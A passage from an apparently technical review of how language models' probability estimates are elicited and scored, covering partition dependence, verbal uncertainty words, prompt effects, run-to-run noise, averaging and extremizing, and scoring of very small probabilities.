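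Dividing the reported probabilities by their total is the right correction only if the error multiplies confidence, whereas partition dependence adds to it. Suppose one of ten outcomes has an 82% chance and the other nine have 2% each, and $\lambda = 0.2$. Asked about each outcome as a yes-or-no question, the model reports 75.6% for the favorite and 11.6% for each of the others, which adds up to 180%. Dividing by 1.8 gives 42% and 6.4%, which leaves the favorite far too low and the others still three times too high. Adding a few absurd distractors would show which kind of error is present, because each would add about ten points to the total under partition dependence and almost nothing if the error is multiplicative.

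### Asking for several candidates

Researchers have long hoped that considering more than one possible answer would improve a model's calibration. In an early test, Tian and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4 for either one answer or four, with a probability for each. *Hearsay or Fact?* (Jhang, 2026) reports that asking for four answers lowered expected calibration error on SciQ and TruthfulQA but raised it on TriviaQA.

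*Hearsay or Fact?* tests a related request, for five estimates of the same event, each with a weight. The models read an image caption and judged how likely a statement about the scene was. In other conversations, they also read a sentence that human annotators had written to make the statement more likely or less likely. Jhang ran this with 15 model configurations on up to 240 caption-statement pairs. There are no outcomes to compare with, but a good report should at least move in the annotated direction. With a single estimate, all 15 configurations did so on average, by 16.1 to 28.9 points. Five estimates, combined into a weighted mean, gave fewer extreme reports in every configuration, but most also responded less to the new sentence. The three original configurations show how much this varied:

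| Model | Reports of at most 5% or at least 95%: one estimate | Same: five estimates | Movement: one estimate | Movement: five estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 29.6% | 4.3% | 18.6 points | 10.7 points |
| OLMo-2-7B | 42.0% | 4.9% | 20.0 points | 6.3 points |
| gpt-6.1-sol | 25.2% | 14.4% | 25.3 points | 22.8 points |

Averaging pulls scattered estimates toward the middle, which could explain the weaker response. To check, Jhang took only the estimate with the highest weight from each answer. For Qwen3-8B, that estimate moved by 14.0 points, so averaging accounts for about 3.3 of the 7.9 points lost. The rest of the loss came with the request for five estimates. For OLMo-2-7B, the estimate with the highest weight moved by only 5.5 points, so averaging explains none of the loss.

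Jhang separated the two effects more cleanly in the experiments with imperfect tests, where the right answer is known. One prompt asked for several estimates, and another also asked for weights. Asking for weights raised the average error by 2.75 percentage points. But when Jhang computed a weighted and an unweighted mean from the same answers, the results differed by only 0.05 points, so the request for weights must have changed the estimates that the models wrote.

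### Words instead of numbers

A model's estimate can also be a word such as "unlikely", which someone else must convert to a number. In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026), Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic asked 19 models, ten times each, what probability each of eleven expressions stands for. The prompt describes no real event, so any oddity in the answers must come from the model's use of language rather than from a mistaken forecast.

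The models ranked the expressions as people do, but gave most of them higher numbers. Their mean for "possible" was about 51%, compared with 37% in a review of studies of people. The means for "likely" and "unlikely" added up to about 96% for models and 85% for people. The upward shift may be about two points larger for negative words such as "improbable", but the evidence for that is weak. When a model tells readers that side effects are "unlikely", they will tend to assume a lower probability than the model assigns to the word.

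Petridis and colleagues also had each model turn a number into a word and, in a new query, turn the word back into a number. GPT-5.5 missed the original number by 4.5 points on average, and Llama3-8B by 27.7. Always answering 50 would give an average error of 25 points. The better models' errors are small for everyday use, but an average over the whole scale is little evidence of whether a 1% risk can be told apart from a 5% one once both are put into words.

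Asking for an explanation made most models' answers more stable, but it also increased the differences between models. Sometimes it led them to misread the task. GPT-5.4 nano reversed the scale and assigned the word "impossible" values as high as 90%. In several trials, gpt-oss-20b ignored the expression "almost certain" and judged how likely the text of the prompt was to occur in ordinary writing, which it put at about 1%. In a forecasting study, such an answer would look like a very large calibration error.

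The number a model gives an uncertainty word also depends on context. Petridis and colleagues cite *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans*, which found that models give the same word a higher number when it accompanies a statement they treat as true.

### Instructions about roles, bias and method

*Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues, 2025) tested whether adding a sentence such as "be careful not to be overconfident" to a prompt improves forecasts. It compared 37 such additions with a plain request on 100 yes-or-no questions, using four older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The table gives some of the results, averaged over the models. A positive change in the Brier score means worse forecasts.

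| Addition to the prompt | Mean distance from 50% | Change in Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.4 points | |
| Warning about anchoring | 11.9 points | +.001 |
| Warning about overconfidence | 13.7 points | .000 |
| Start from the base rate | 15.9 points | −.011 |
| Role of a superforecaster | 17.1 points | −.001 |
| Reason step by step | 17.2 points | −.011 |
| Propose, evaluate and select | 17.5 points | +.033 |
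| Bayesian reasoning | 19.9 points | +.030 |

The warning about overconfidence did not bring forecasts closer to 50%. Telling the model to act as a superforecaster (a person with an outstanding forecasting record) made them more extreme but no more accurate. Only the last two changes in accuracy are statistically significant, and both are declines. In *OptimismBench*, warning GPT-5.4 that AI systems tend to be optimistic lowered its mean estimate by 3.6 points, but its skew stayed positive.

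The prompts "reason step by step" and "propose, evaluate and select" produced forecasts that were almost equally far from 50%, but their Brier scores differed by .044. If the prompts had only moved the same estimates further from 50%, the scores should have been similar. At least one prompt probably changed which events the models rated as likely.

### Telling a change of expression from a change of estimate

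Some changes to a prompt ought to change the estimate. In *Hearsay or Fact?*, Jhang added a sentence to the prompt, introducing it either as something "you learned" or with "Someone said that". The hearsay wording reduced the sentence's effect on the estimate in 13 of the 15 configurations, by 2.0 to 8.9 points. Hearsay is weaker evidence, so a smaller effect is reasonable and need not be an elicitation artifact. But doubt about the source should weaken supporting and opposing sentences alike, and OLMo-2-7B did not follow that pattern. Supporting sentences raised its estimates by 14.4 points when stated as fact and by 4.7 as hearsay, while opposing sentences lowered them by about 26 points either way.

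The prompt can also affect how strongly a model responds to evidence. Farmer, Kochar and Lee (2026), in *Empirical Characterization of Inference-Time Elicited Probability Transformations in Large Language Models*, collected probabilities for candidate answers before and after the models saw evidence about them. The results roughly followed

$$\log(\text{new}) = \alpha\,[\log(\text{old}) + \log(\text{evidence})] + c$$

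and $\alpha$ varied with the prompting method. A study that compares two prompts should therefore supply identical evidence, and even then a difference may come from how the model weighs it.

A researcher can first check whether two prompts rank the events in the same order. If a prompt changes only how the model expresses its estimates, it passes every estimate through the same increasing function, so the ranking stays the same apart from ties and random variation. If the rankings differ more between two prompts than between two runs of one prompt, the estimates themselves have probably changed. Matching rankings are less informative, because a prompt could also raise all the estimates without changing their order.

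A stronger design holds the reasoning constant by having the model reason about a question once and stopping it before it writes any probability. The researcher then copies that text into several new conversations that differ only in the final request: the chance that the event happens, the chance that it doesn't, or a probability for each of ten outcomes. Since the written reasoning is identical, it can't explain any difference between the reports.

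The same method can divide the effect of a cautious instruction between the two routes. Suppose the researcher combines reasoning written under a neutral and a cautious prompt with a neutral and a cautious final request, and gets these reports:

| Source of the reasoning | Neutral final request | Cautious final request |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral prompt | 4% | 7% |
| Cautious prompt | 6% | 10% |

Changing only the reasoning adds 0.43 to the log-odds, changing only the final request adds 0.59, and changing both adds 0.98, close to the sum of the separate effects. So about two-fifths of the effect comes from the change in reasoning and the rest from the change in the final request.

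This division is still approximate. A model keeps computing as it reads the final request, so it may revise its estimate without writing anything. The reasoning may also contain phrases like "very unlikely" that settle the answer before the request arrives, which would make the request look less important than it is. The design also works only if researchers can see and replace the model's reasoning. When the reasoning is hidden, they can compare rankings, or reword questions whose correct probability is known, such as the draw from a box of balls, since the new wording gives no reason to change the answer.

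## Random variation between answers, and what averaging does to forecasts

A language model can answer the same forecasting question five times and give five different probabilities. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* describes one question on which five runs of an AI agent all started at 50%. The runs searched for different things and found different evidence, and their final estimates had a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. For Gemini 3.1 Pro on prediction-market questions, the standard deviation between runs averaged 9.4 points. It fell to 3.0 when the system kept a running summary of its evidence and current estimate.

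Random variation between answers lowers the calibration slope, which makes a model look overconfident. Averaging several answers raises the slope and can push it above 1, which makes the same model look too cautious. Both changes can occur even when the model's underlying probabilities are accurate.

### How random error makes accurate beliefs look overconfident

Psychologists encountered this problem when two lines of research seemed to contradict each other. People's probability judgments were too close to 50% when researchers compared them with known probabilities, but too extreme when researchers grouped them by the number stated and checked how often people were right. *Simultaneous Overconfidence and Underconfidence* (Erev, Wallsten and Budescu, 1994) showed that random error can produce both patterns at once, even if the beliefs behind the judgments are accurate.

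When someone reports a probability of 95% for many events, random error has raised some of those reports from a belief of 90% and lowered others from a belief of 98%. If moderate beliefs are more common than extreme ones, it has raised more of the reports than it has lowered, so fewer than 95% of the events happen.

The size of the effect follows from a short derivation. Let $x$ be the log-odds of a calibrated belief and $r$ the log-odds of the report:

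$$r = x + \varepsilon, \qquad \operatorname{Var}(\varepsilon) = \sigma^2$$

If $x$ and $\varepsilon$ are independent, normally distributed and centered on zero, the average belief behind a given report is

$$\mathbb{E}[x \mid r] = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(x,r)}{\operatorname{Var}(r)}\,r = \frac{\operatorname{Var}(x)}{\operatorname{Var}(x)+\sigma^2}\,r$$

Because the beliefs are calibrated, the fraction in front of $r$ is approximately the calibration slope. If the beliefs have a standard deviation of 1.5 and the error has a standard deviation of 1, the slope is 2.25/3.25, or about 0.69. A report of 95% has log-odds of 2.94. Multiplying by the slope gives 2.04, so events reported at 95% happen about 88% of the time.

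This is an approximation because it converts the average log-odds into a probability instead of averaging the probabilities themselves. The beliefs behind a 95% report vary, and averaging their probabilities gives 86%, which corresponds to a slope of about 0.61.

Grouping the same events by their true probability makes the reports look compressed, although they haven't changed. An error of one unit turns a belief of 95% into a report of 98% or 87%, and the average report over the whole range of errors is 93%.

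Researchers group language models' answers by true probability in some studies and by reported probability in others. They know the true probability only in constructed problems, such as draws from a box of balls, so they have to group real forecasts by reported probability. Random error alone could therefore lead a study of the first kind to find compression and a study of the second kind to find overconfidence in the same model.

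Random error pulls frequencies toward the average belief for the collection, which isn't always 50%. If the average log-odds are −3 (a probability of about 5%) and the amounts of variation are the same, events reported at 50% happen only about 28% of the time. A study of only those reports might conclude that the model overstates every probability.

Harvey (1997) objects that those who explain overconfidence by random error use the word for a different phenomenon from the one psychologists set out to explain. The objection matters because "overconfidence" can also mean that average confidence exceeds average accuracy, and random error that averages zero doesn't produce that on a representative set of questions. If a model is right 90% of the time and every belief is 90%, an error with a standard deviation of 1 in log-odds lowers mean confidence to about 87%.

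In the experiment with open conjectures, ChatGPT listed only those it rated at least 50% likely to resolve. A conjecture was more likely to be listed if random error had raised its rating, so this selection may explain some of the gap between stated confidence and success.

### Noisy sampling and a pull toward 50%

Some theories of human judgment explain where the random error comes from. "Probability theory plus noise", which Costello and Watts proposed in 2014, assumes that people estimate a probability by recalling or imagining cases and counting those in which the event happens. Each case has a chance $d$ of being misread, so an event with an underlying probability $\theta$ gets the average report

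$$(1-d)\,\theta + d\,(1-\theta) = d + (1-2d)\,\theta$$

The Bayesian sampler assumes that people count the cases correctly but know that a small sample is unreliable, so they combine it with a prior. With $N$ cases and a symmetric prior of strength $\beta$, the mean and variance of the reports are

$$\frac{N\theta+\beta}{N+2\beta} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{N\,\theta(1-\theta)}{(N+2\beta)^2}$$

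With $N=10$ and $\beta=1$, an event with a 2% chance gets an average report of 10%, and one with a 98% chance gets 90%. The noise account predicts the same averages if $d = 1/12$. Under both accounts, averaging thousands of answers would remove the random variation but leave the pull toward 50%, which distinguishes both from simple error in log-odds.

This pull toward 50% need not be a mistake. Suppose underlying probabilities are spread evenly from 0% to 100%, as a prior with $\beta=1$ assumes. Someone who counts 10 cases out of 10 reports 11/12, or about 92%, and about 92% of all events with that count happen. The reports are less spread out than the underlying probabilities, but they are perfectly calibrated. Reporting the raw proportion of 100% would be overconfident.

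Marchiori, Di Guida and Erev also attribute opposite biases to separate causes. They argue that relying on small samples of past experience is enough to make people overconfident, while confusing the current task with earlier ones is enough to make them too conservative.

Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, tested four models against these theories: GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two sizes of Meta's LLaMA-2. They used 24 pairs of events, such as rainy and cold weather on a random day in England. The models judged each event and its combinations with the other one separately, and the researchers then put the answers into sums that should equal zero. If every report equals $c + (1-2c)\theta$, each added term contributes $c$ and each subtracted term removes it. In the example above, $c$ is 1/12:

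| Sum of reported probabilities | Correct value | Value with the pull | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| P(A) + P(B and not A) − P(A or B) | 0 | $c$ | .083 |
| P(A and B) + P(A and not B) + P(B and not A) − P(A or B) | 0 | $2c$ | .167 |

The models' answers followed this pattern, as people's do. Sums with equal numbers of added and subtracted terms were near zero. The more the added terms outnumbered the subtracted ones, the further the sum was from zero. The larger model in each family was more coherent, but no model was fully coherent.

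These sums can detect compression without outcome data, which the complement test from *OptimismBench* can't do, but they don't identify its cause. A model that answered 50% to every question or leaned toward equal shares for "yes" and "no" would show the same pattern. An excess of $a$ on every outcome named in a question would also raise the second sum in the table to $c+a$. The complement test measures twice that excess, so subtracting half of its result from the second sum leaves $c$.

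Zhu and Griffiths also asked each question five times at a temperature of 1. The answers varied most when their average was near 50% and least near 0% and 100%, as the Bayesian sampler predicts. Random error in log-odds would give a similar curve, because reports near the ends of a bounded scale have little room to vary, and this weakens the evidence for the sampler. Zhu and Griffiths favor the Bayesian sampler because other research links next-word prediction to implicit Bayesian inference, but they acknowledge that the answers don't qualitatively distinguish it from the noise account.

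Current models are much more coherent when the prompt contains the information needed to work out the answer. In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) gave seven models records to reason from and tested whether their answers were consistent with each other. A model's overall probability for an event should equal the average of its probabilities under each possible explanation, weighted by how likely the model rates that explanation. The mean gap between the two was 0.08 in log-odds for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and 0.12 for Claude Opus 5.5. A gap of 0.08 is two percentage points at 50% and about 0.4 points at 5%. Longer reasoning was not associated with better coherence. Potash also asked some questions in three wordings to separate lasting incoherence from variation caused by rewording.

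Forecasts of real events are less coherent, and averaging can show how much of the problem is random. Yuan and colleagues asked a GPT-5.1 forecaster about events and their complements, and about sets of outcomes of which exactly one must happen. In each case the probabilities should add up to 1. They then averaged ten runs per question. If the runs are independent, averaging ten of them removes 90% of the squared error that comes from random variation and none of the error that every run repeats, so the two amounts can be worked out:

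| Probabilities that should add up to 1 | Squared error, one run | Squared error, mean of ten runs | Share due to random variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| An event and its complement | .047 | .011 | 85% |
| Three or more exclusive outcomes | .224 | .176 | 24% |

Most of the inconsistency between the probabilities of an event and its complement was therefore random. With three or more outcomes, most of the inconsistency was systematic, and the sum of the probabilities would typically differ from 1 by about 0.4 even after averaging an unlimited number of answers. Partition dependence could cause such an error, because a pull toward 50% on each yes-or-no question cancels out over two outcomes but adds up over three or more.

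### Why an average may need stretching

Averaging percentages pulls a forecast toward 50% through arithmetic alone. The mean of 99% and 80% is 89.5%, but averaging their log-odds gives 95%. The effect is small when the forecasts are close together.

Differences in information can have a much larger effect. Suppose two forecasters start at 50%, and each finds a separate piece of evidence that is four times as likely if the event is going to happen. Each correctly says 80%, so their average is also 80%. Someone with both pieces would multiply the odds by 16 and say 94%. Doubling the log-odds of the average gives the same 94%. Forecasters call this correction extremizing. If both had found the same piece of evidence, 80% would already be right and extremizing would make the forecast worse.

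The Bayesian sampler behaves in the same way if it draws a fresh sample for each answer. Its single answers are calibrated, but for events with a 98% chance they average 90% in the long run. Correcting that average requires multiplying its log-odds by 1.77, although no single answer was too cautious.

A simple relation connects the calibration slope of single answers, $b_1$, with the slope after averaging the log-odds of $n$ answers, $b_n$:

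$$\frac{b_n}{b_1} \approx \frac{\operatorname{Var}(r_1)}{\operatorname{Var}(\bar r_n)}$$

Here $r_1$ is the log-odds of a single answer, $\bar r_n$ is the mean log-odds of $n$ answers, and the variances are taken across all questions. Each slope is the covariance of the reports with the log-odds of the event, divided by the variance of the reports. Averaging leaves the covariance unchanged and reduces the variance, so the slope rises. It rises by the same factor whether the answers differ because of random error or because each contains different information. The rise therefore can't distinguish the two cases, which makes the starting point $b_1$ important.

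Repeated runs of one model share their training, so they may add little information unless each run does its own search. Using several models doesn't guarantee much variety either. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2026) describes research in which frontier models' forecasts were highly correlated, so combining the most accurate individual models did not always give the best combined forecast.

### Stretched averages and stretched single forecasts

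Alur and colleagues provide the best-known evidence that language models give probabilities too close to 50%. Their AIA Forecaster runs OpenAI's o3 ten times per question, with a separate search each time. On questions from the public benchmark ForecastBench, a single forecast had a Brier score of .1182 and the mean of ten had .1140. Platt scaling with a fixed coefficient of √3 then improved the score to .1076. A larger coefficient, 2.27, would have worked best.

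Alur and colleagues took the coefficient √3 from a 2022 paper by Eric Neyman and Tim Roughgarden on combining forecasts from several experts, so it is not an estimate of how much a language model hedges. The same correction also improves human forecasts, with a best coefficient of 1.72 when applied to the median of superforecasters' forecasts for each event. Compression in combined forecasts therefore occurs with people as well as language models.

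Yuan and colleagues used the same coefficient a year later, and their GPT-5.1 forecaster's Brier score worsened from .1517 to .1542. One passage in their paper calls the forecasts that they scaled an "ensemble mean", but the definitions and the starting score show that they were single runs. The two studies therefore tested different things:

| Brier score | One run | One run, scaled by √3 | Mean of ten | Mean of ten, scaled by √3 |
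|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alur and colleagues (o3) | .1182 | not reported | .1140 | .1076 |
| Yuan and colleagues (GPT-5.1) | .1517 | .1542 | .1417 | not reported |

Stretching a single forecast also stretches its random error. In the GPT-5.1 study, stretching raised the squared inconsistency between events and their complements by 61%. GPT-5.1's runs also varied more than o3's. Averaging ten runs removes nine-tenths of the between-run variance from the Brier score, so the gain from averaging implies a typical standard deviation of 10.5 percentage points for GPT-5.1 and 6.8 points for o3.

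GPT-5.1's single forecasts may still have been cautious even though a coefficient of √3 failed. If the Brier score worsens about equally on either side of the best coefficient, that coefficient was below roughly 1.4 but could have been above 1. The studies also differ in model, questions and prompt, so we can't attribute the difference in their results to averaging alone.

Averaging probably explains only part of the 2.27 as well. Near 70%, a standard deviation of 6.8 points is about 0.3 in log-odds. If the forecasts for different questions have a standard deviation of 1.5 in log-odds, averaging ten runs raises the slope by only about 4%. The increase would be larger if the runs disagreed a lot at extreme probabilities, where a small difference in percentage points is a large one in log-odds. Averaging percentages instead of log-odds also moves forecasts toward 50%, but this effect was evidently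 small, because the median, which largely avoids it, scored .1138, almost the same as the mean. This rough calculation suggests that o3's single answers were already too close to 50%. The best coefficient for single forecasts would show whether that is right, but Alur and colleagues don't report it.

They quote some of o3's reasoning. Asked whether César Cielo would still hold the world record in the 50-meter freestyle a month later, the model calculated a more than 99% chance that the record would survive any given week. It then lowered its forecast from 98% to 97% to "hedge these low-but-non-zero unknowns". This is direct evidence that o3 adjusted one answer out of caution, but not that the adjustment was an error, since the month included the Paris Olympics, when swimmers were more likely than usual to break records.

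In another example, o3 gave a 60% probability that a bond index would rise, and the index had risen in about 61% of past months. It did rise, but one outcome doesn't show that 60% was too low.

Other averaged forecasts haven't needed stretching. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* combined five runs of Gemini 3.1 Pro and found no clear overall gain from Platt scaling. The prompts for market questions included the market price, which may have left less to correct. The paper also tested a rule that could pull the combined forecast toward 50% when the runs disagreed, but tuning set the pull to zero. The rule couldn't push forecasts away from 50%, so this result doesn't show whether stretching would have helped.

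### Evidence from single answers

Some models are overconfident in single forecasts. Dai, Teehan and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty*, collected one forecast per question from each of seven models at a temperature of zero. The questions came from Polymarket and the forecasting site Metaculus, and the forecasts were too extreme. Averaging several answers helped the four models in their main comparison:

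| Model | Answers averaged | Brier score: one answer | Brier score: average | ECE: one answer | ECE: average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3 | .146 | .143 | .104 | .100 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 10 | .157 | .151 | .119 | .099 |
| Qwen3-32B | 10 | .158 | .143 | .111 | .097 |
| Qwen3-8B | 10 | .185 | .169 | .164 | .148 |

Averaging made the forecasts less extreme, and for Qwen3-32B it also made them better at separating events that happened from those that didn't. The AUROC rose from .661 to .700, an improvement that recalibration with a single increasing curve can't produce.

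Most of the calibration error remained after averaging, so random variation between runs can't be its main cause. Random error can still be present at a temperature of zero, because a model may misread a question in the same way every time. An error that is fixed for one question but varies across questions lowers the slope just as run-to-run variation does, and averaging repeated answers to the same prompt won't remove it.

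Dai, Teehan and colleagues also fitted Platt scaling to past questions. This reduced Qwen3-32B's Brier score from .158 to .142 on later questions from the same two sites, but raised it from .238 to .251 on Kalshi questions. A correction that improves forecasts on one set of questions can therefore worsen them on another, even with the same model and number of answers.

Yang and colleagues compared single forecasts with Kalshi's market prices in their benchmark, Prophet Arena. Most models' forecasts were less extreme than the prices. Llama 4 Scout rarely gave a probability close to 1 even when the market price was, while GPT-5 and Grok 4 stayed closer to the market. Claude Sonnet 4 sometimes went slightly above prices of 50 to 60 cents but rarely gave very high probabilities. Yang and colleagues call this pattern conservatism. Averaging can't have caused it, so the finding looks like good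 evidence of caution in single answers.

Including only contracts on events that happened seriously weakens the comparison, because it favors the better-informed forecaster. Suppose market prices reflect a decisive news report and are correctly set at 95% for some events and 5% for an equal number of others. A model without that information correctly assigns 50% to all of them. Among the events that happen, the average market price is 90.5% and the model's average forecast is 50%, even though both are perfectly calibrated across all the events. The models in Prophet Arena were given market prices in their prompts, but a model that gives those prices less than full weight will still show a smaller gap of the same kind.

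Measured against outcomes, however, the models were better calibrated than the market. On the full set of 1,367 events, the ECE was .042 for GPT-5, .043 for Grok 4 and .041 for Claude Sonnet 4, compared with .069 for the market. The models' distance from market prices therefore can't be read as miscalibration. They may still be somewhat too cautious, because ECE doesn't show the direction of an error.

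Prophet Arena also illustrates that averaging has little effect when answers barely vary. Yang and colleagues averaged forecasts from four versions of the prompt on 100 events. GPT-5's Brier score moved from .165 to .160 and its ECE from .020 to .024.

Counting yes-or-no answers worked much worse. When Yang and colleagues asked GPT-5 ten times whether an event would happen and used the share of "yes" answers as the probability, its Brier score was .239 and its ECE .071. A model that puts an event at 70% may say "yes" all ten times, which turns 70% into 100%. The variation between such answers measures how consistently the model puts the event on the same side of 50%, not how likely the event is.

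### Estimating the slope before and after averaging

A study can separate these explanations by calculating the calibration slope twice, once for single answers and once for averages of those answers. The table applies the formulas above to four hypothetical models, with ten answers per question. Where answers vary between runs, their standard deviation is 1 in log-odds. The cautious models divide the log-odds of their estimates by 1.56, like the example model that reports 5% for 1% events.

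| What produces the answers | Slope, single answers | Slope, average of ten |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate estimates with random error | 0.69 | 0.96 |
| Calibrated answers, each based on partly different evidence | 1.00 | 1.38 |
| Cautious reports without random error | 1.56 | 1.56 |
| Cautious reports with random error | 0.75 | 1.41 |

Researchers who measured only the slope for averaged answers could hardly distinguish calibrated answers based on different evidence (1.38) from cautious reports with random error (1.41). If they measured only the slope for single answers, they could mistake those cautious reports (0.75) for overconfidence. Distinguishing all four cases requires both slopes.

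The table also shows why a recalibration coefficient fitted to averages shouldn't be applied to single forecasts. In the second row, multiplying log-odds by 1.38 corrects the average of ten answers but makes single answers overconfident.

The averages should use log-odds, because averaging percentages would add compression of its own. If some answers are 0% or 100%, whose log-odds are infinite, the median is a practical substitute. Estimating the slopes also requires many resolved questions. With an interval as wide as the brain-hemorrhage study's (0.44 to 1.18), the first two rows would be indistinguishable before averaging.

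The result is easier to interpret if every run gets the same documents, because the runs then can't differ in the evidence they find. In that case, a slope that stays clearly above 1 after averaging suggests that each answer is too cautious. Averaging doesn't show whether the caution is in the model's estimate or in the number it chooses to express that estimate. Runs may still notice different facts in the same documents, which has the same effect as finding different evidence. Copying the same written reasoning into every run, as in the test of prompt wording, reduces this problem.

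If the slope stays below 1 after averaging, the model may be genuinely overconfident, or it may make errors that are specific to each question and the same in every run. Rewording each question several times, as Potash did, turns some of these fixed errors into variation that averaging can remove. If the slope then rises toward 1, the wording caused part of the apparent overconfidence.

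## Very small and very large probabilities

A report of 1% for an event with a 0.1% chance is off by less than one percentage point, yet it overstates the chance tenfold. An insurer who priced a policy from it would charge about ten times the expected loss. Likewise, a report of 99% for a system that works 99.9% of the time overstates its failure rate tenfold.

### The floor on a percentage scale

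A whole-number percentage scale has no values between 0% and 1%, so a model with an estimate of 0.1% has to write either 0%, which means impossible, or 1%. If it avoids 0%, every estimate below 1% becomes 1%, including one in a million. Words leave a similar gap. Of the eleven expressions that Petridis and colleagues tested, the two lowest were "impossible" and "very unlikely".

This floor can look like compression. Suppose a model reports every probability from 1% to 99% correctly but writes 1% for 0.1% and 99% for 99.9%. The calibration slope between those two reports is 1.5, almost the same as for the model that reports 5% for 1% events. Fitting the slope only to reports between 5% and 95% distinguishes the two models, because a floor leaves that slope at 1.

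Random error also has more effect near a boundary, where it can only push the average inward. If the log-odds of an estimate of 0.1% vary with a standard deviation of 1, the average report is 0.16%. Replacing unreadable answers with 50% also distorts the average more here. If all the other answers are 0.1%, one such replacement in 500 doubles the average. The median stays at 0.1% in both cases.

Many pipelines clip reported probabilities, for example to the range from 1% to 99%, to avoid an infinite penalty under the log score. After clipping at 1%, reports of 0.5% and 0.001% get the same score. Clipping also hides false certainty, since a report of 0% for an event with a 3% chance counts as 1%. A researcher who sees only the clipped numbers may think the model avoided extreme estimates when the software removed them.

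### How scores treat tail errors

For an event with a true chance of 0.1%, these are the expected costs of a wrong report, measured from the score of a correct one:

| Report | Brier cost | Log cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | .000081 | .0067 |
| 0.2% | .000001 | .0003 |
| 0.01% | .0000008 | .0014 |
| 0% | .000001 | infinite |

Reporting 1% for an event with a true probability of 0.1% raises the expected Brier score by as much as reporting 50.9% for a fair coin. If a tenth of a benchmark's questions had this error, the average score would change by 0.000008, which disappears when researchers round to four decimals. The log score penalizes the 1% report about 42 times as heavily as the coin error.

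Serafini, Naylor and colleagues (2021), in *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules*, used a true chance of 0.1% because it is comparable to the estimated chance of a strong earthquake near L'Aquila in the days before one struck. They show that, on average, a forecast of zero gets a better Brier score than any forecast above twice the true chance. A forecaster who calls the earthquake impossible would therefore score better on average than one who gives it a 0.3% chance.

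The log score has a bias of its own. When two reports are wrong by the same factor, it usually penalizes the overestimate more: in the table, 1% costs almost five times as much as 0.01%. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, propose a family of scores that makes this choice explicit. For a true probability $q$ and an estimate $p$, the penalty is

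$$B(q \mid p) = \int_q^p (t-q)\,(t+\varepsilon)^{-\alpha}\,dt$$

The constant $\varepsilon$ keeps the penalty finite when the estimate is zero. With $\alpha=0$ the formula gives squared error, up to a constant factor. Above $\alpha=1.5$ it penalizes an underestimate more than an overestimate by the same factor, and below 1.5 it does the reverse. For small probabilities the log score behaves like $\alpha=1$, which explains its bias. With $\alpha=2$ and $\varepsilon=0$, the penalty is 1.4 for the report of 1% and 6.7 for the report of 0.01%.

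The choice of how to penalize errors can change which estimation method performs best. Parulekar and Liu compared ways of estimating how often a small language model's most probable next token will be a particular rare one, for probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. A method that tended to overestimate did best when underestimates were penalized heavily, while a less biased method usually did best when the penalties were roughly symmetric.

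When a benchmark mixes rare events with more common ones, the overall score barely reflects skill on the rare events. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* gives an example with 50 questions at a base rate of 50% and 50 at 5%. A forecaster who predicts every rare event perfectly but only predicts the base rate on the other questions gets a Brier score of about .125. One who only predicts the base rate on the rare events but improves from .25 to .15 on the other questions gets a better score, about .10.

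Calibration measures also reward constant forecasts of rare events. The same paper gives the example of 100 cardinals, one of whom will become pope. Giving each of them a 1% chance is perfectly calibrated. Giving 10% to each of five front-runners, including the eventual winner, and 0.5% to each of the others is less well calibrated, but it lowers the average log penalty from .056 to .032.

Mistakes in recording outcomes do the most damage in the tails. If a benchmark records 1% of outcomes the wrong way round, events with a 0.1% chance appear to happen 1.1% of the time. An accurate forecaster then seems to understate the risk elevenfold, while a model stuck at a floor of 1% looks well calibrated. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* cites error rates of 1% to 5% for one automated way of resolving questions. It also shows that, if true chances range evenly from 0 to 1 and a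 fraction $\eta$ of outcomes is wrong, a forecaster can improve its log score by clipping its own reports. The best lower limit is

$$t^* = \frac{2\eta}{1+2\eta}$$

which is 2% for an error rate of 1%, and 9% for an error rate of 5%. A model trained on such data with the log score would have a reason to avoid extreme reports even when it was sure.

### How many outcomes a test needs

To tell a stated probability $p_0$ from a true frequency $p_1$, with a two-sided significance level of 5% and an 80% chance of detecting the difference, a study needs about

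$$n = \left(\frac{1.96\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)} + 0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}}{p_0-p_1}\right)^2$$

independent questions. In each row below, the report is twice the true frequency:

| Stated | True | Questions needed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 29 |
| 10% | 5% | 240 |
| 1% | 0.5% | 2,600 |
| 0.1% | 0.05% | 26,000 |

All of these questions must have the same stated probability. Yang and colleagues measured calibration on a total of 1,367 events across the whole range of probabilities. Even if none of 300 events with a stated probability of 1% happens, that is weak evidence that 1% was too high, since a correct 1% would produce the same result about one time in twenty. Betting researchers could measure the overpricing of longshots because they had records of millions of bets.

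Questions whose outcomes share a cause provide less information than the same number of independent questions. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) includes 4,655 yes-or-no questions about the strategy game Freeciv, but they come from only 11 simulated worlds, and one war can determine the answers to many of them.

Calibration plots are too coarse to replace such a test. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* describes models as fairly well calibrated for events with a probability below 10%. But on a plot from 0 to 100%, a tenfold error at 0.1% lies less than one percentage point from the diagonal.

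### Formats with room near zero

Several response formats can express 0.1% without a floor, and each invites a different mistake:

| Format | 0.1% becomes | Likely mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage with decimals | 0.1% | The model keeps to whole numbers |
| Decimal from 0 to 1 | 0.001 | A missing zero changes the value tenfold |
| Odds | 999 to 1 against | Reversing the odds gives 99.9% |
| 1 in N | 1 in 1,000 | N follows the examples in the prompt |
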